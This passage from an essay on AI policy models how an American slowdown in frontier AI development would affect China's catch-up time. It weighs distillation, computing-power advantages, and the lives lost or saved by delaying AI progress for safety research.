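In general, let *G* be the gap in points, *g* the normal monthly improvement, *k* the share of that pace the leader keeps, and *u* the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. The follower catches up after

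*G* / (*g* × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *u*)) months.

If China's progress did not depend on American help, China would catch up in eight months. If half of it did, catching up would take sixteen. The calculation probably underestimates how quickly China would close the gap at first, because a follower four months behind still has four months of earlier American advances to copy. Some American help, such as smuggled chips, would also keep contributing at its old rate after American research slowed.

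tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and developers can do something about it. If American developers halved their pace and also cut off the half of Chinese progress that depended on them, Chinese models would improve by 5 points a month and the gap would stay at 40. Defences against copying and a deliberate slowdown can therefore support each other, even though people usually defend them for opposite reasons.

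The effect of a slowdown on the United States' lead therefore depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese developers' progress. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of those developers' strategy, the United States would lose little of its lead by slowing down. If *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* is right that their progress would continue largely unhindered without it, the United States would lose much more, and blocking distillers would do little to prevent that.

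Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down even if Chinese progress were mostly homegrown, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could let its lead shrink while it worked on safety and speed up again later. This assumes that export controls hold and that the developer notices in time that it has to speed up.

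### Lost benefits and extra time

If imitation or policy reduced investment in better models, people would disagree about whether that was a loss. Amodei argues both sides in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to speed up economic growth, so any delay would harm people. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make the models safer. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

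The disagreement is about how much a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, and an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people. A one-year delay would mean a million deaths that better AI would have prevented, so on this measure it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who expects the extra year not to lower the chance at all will oppose the delay, however large the possible catastrophe. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead could last, and so would require an agreement with China.

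Lower investment caused by imitation is also a poor substitute for a planned slowdown. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one reader notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A company whose rents have collapsed, however, may have to cut both capabilities and safety research. Followers' progress may not slow, and their distilled models may lack the leader's safeguards.
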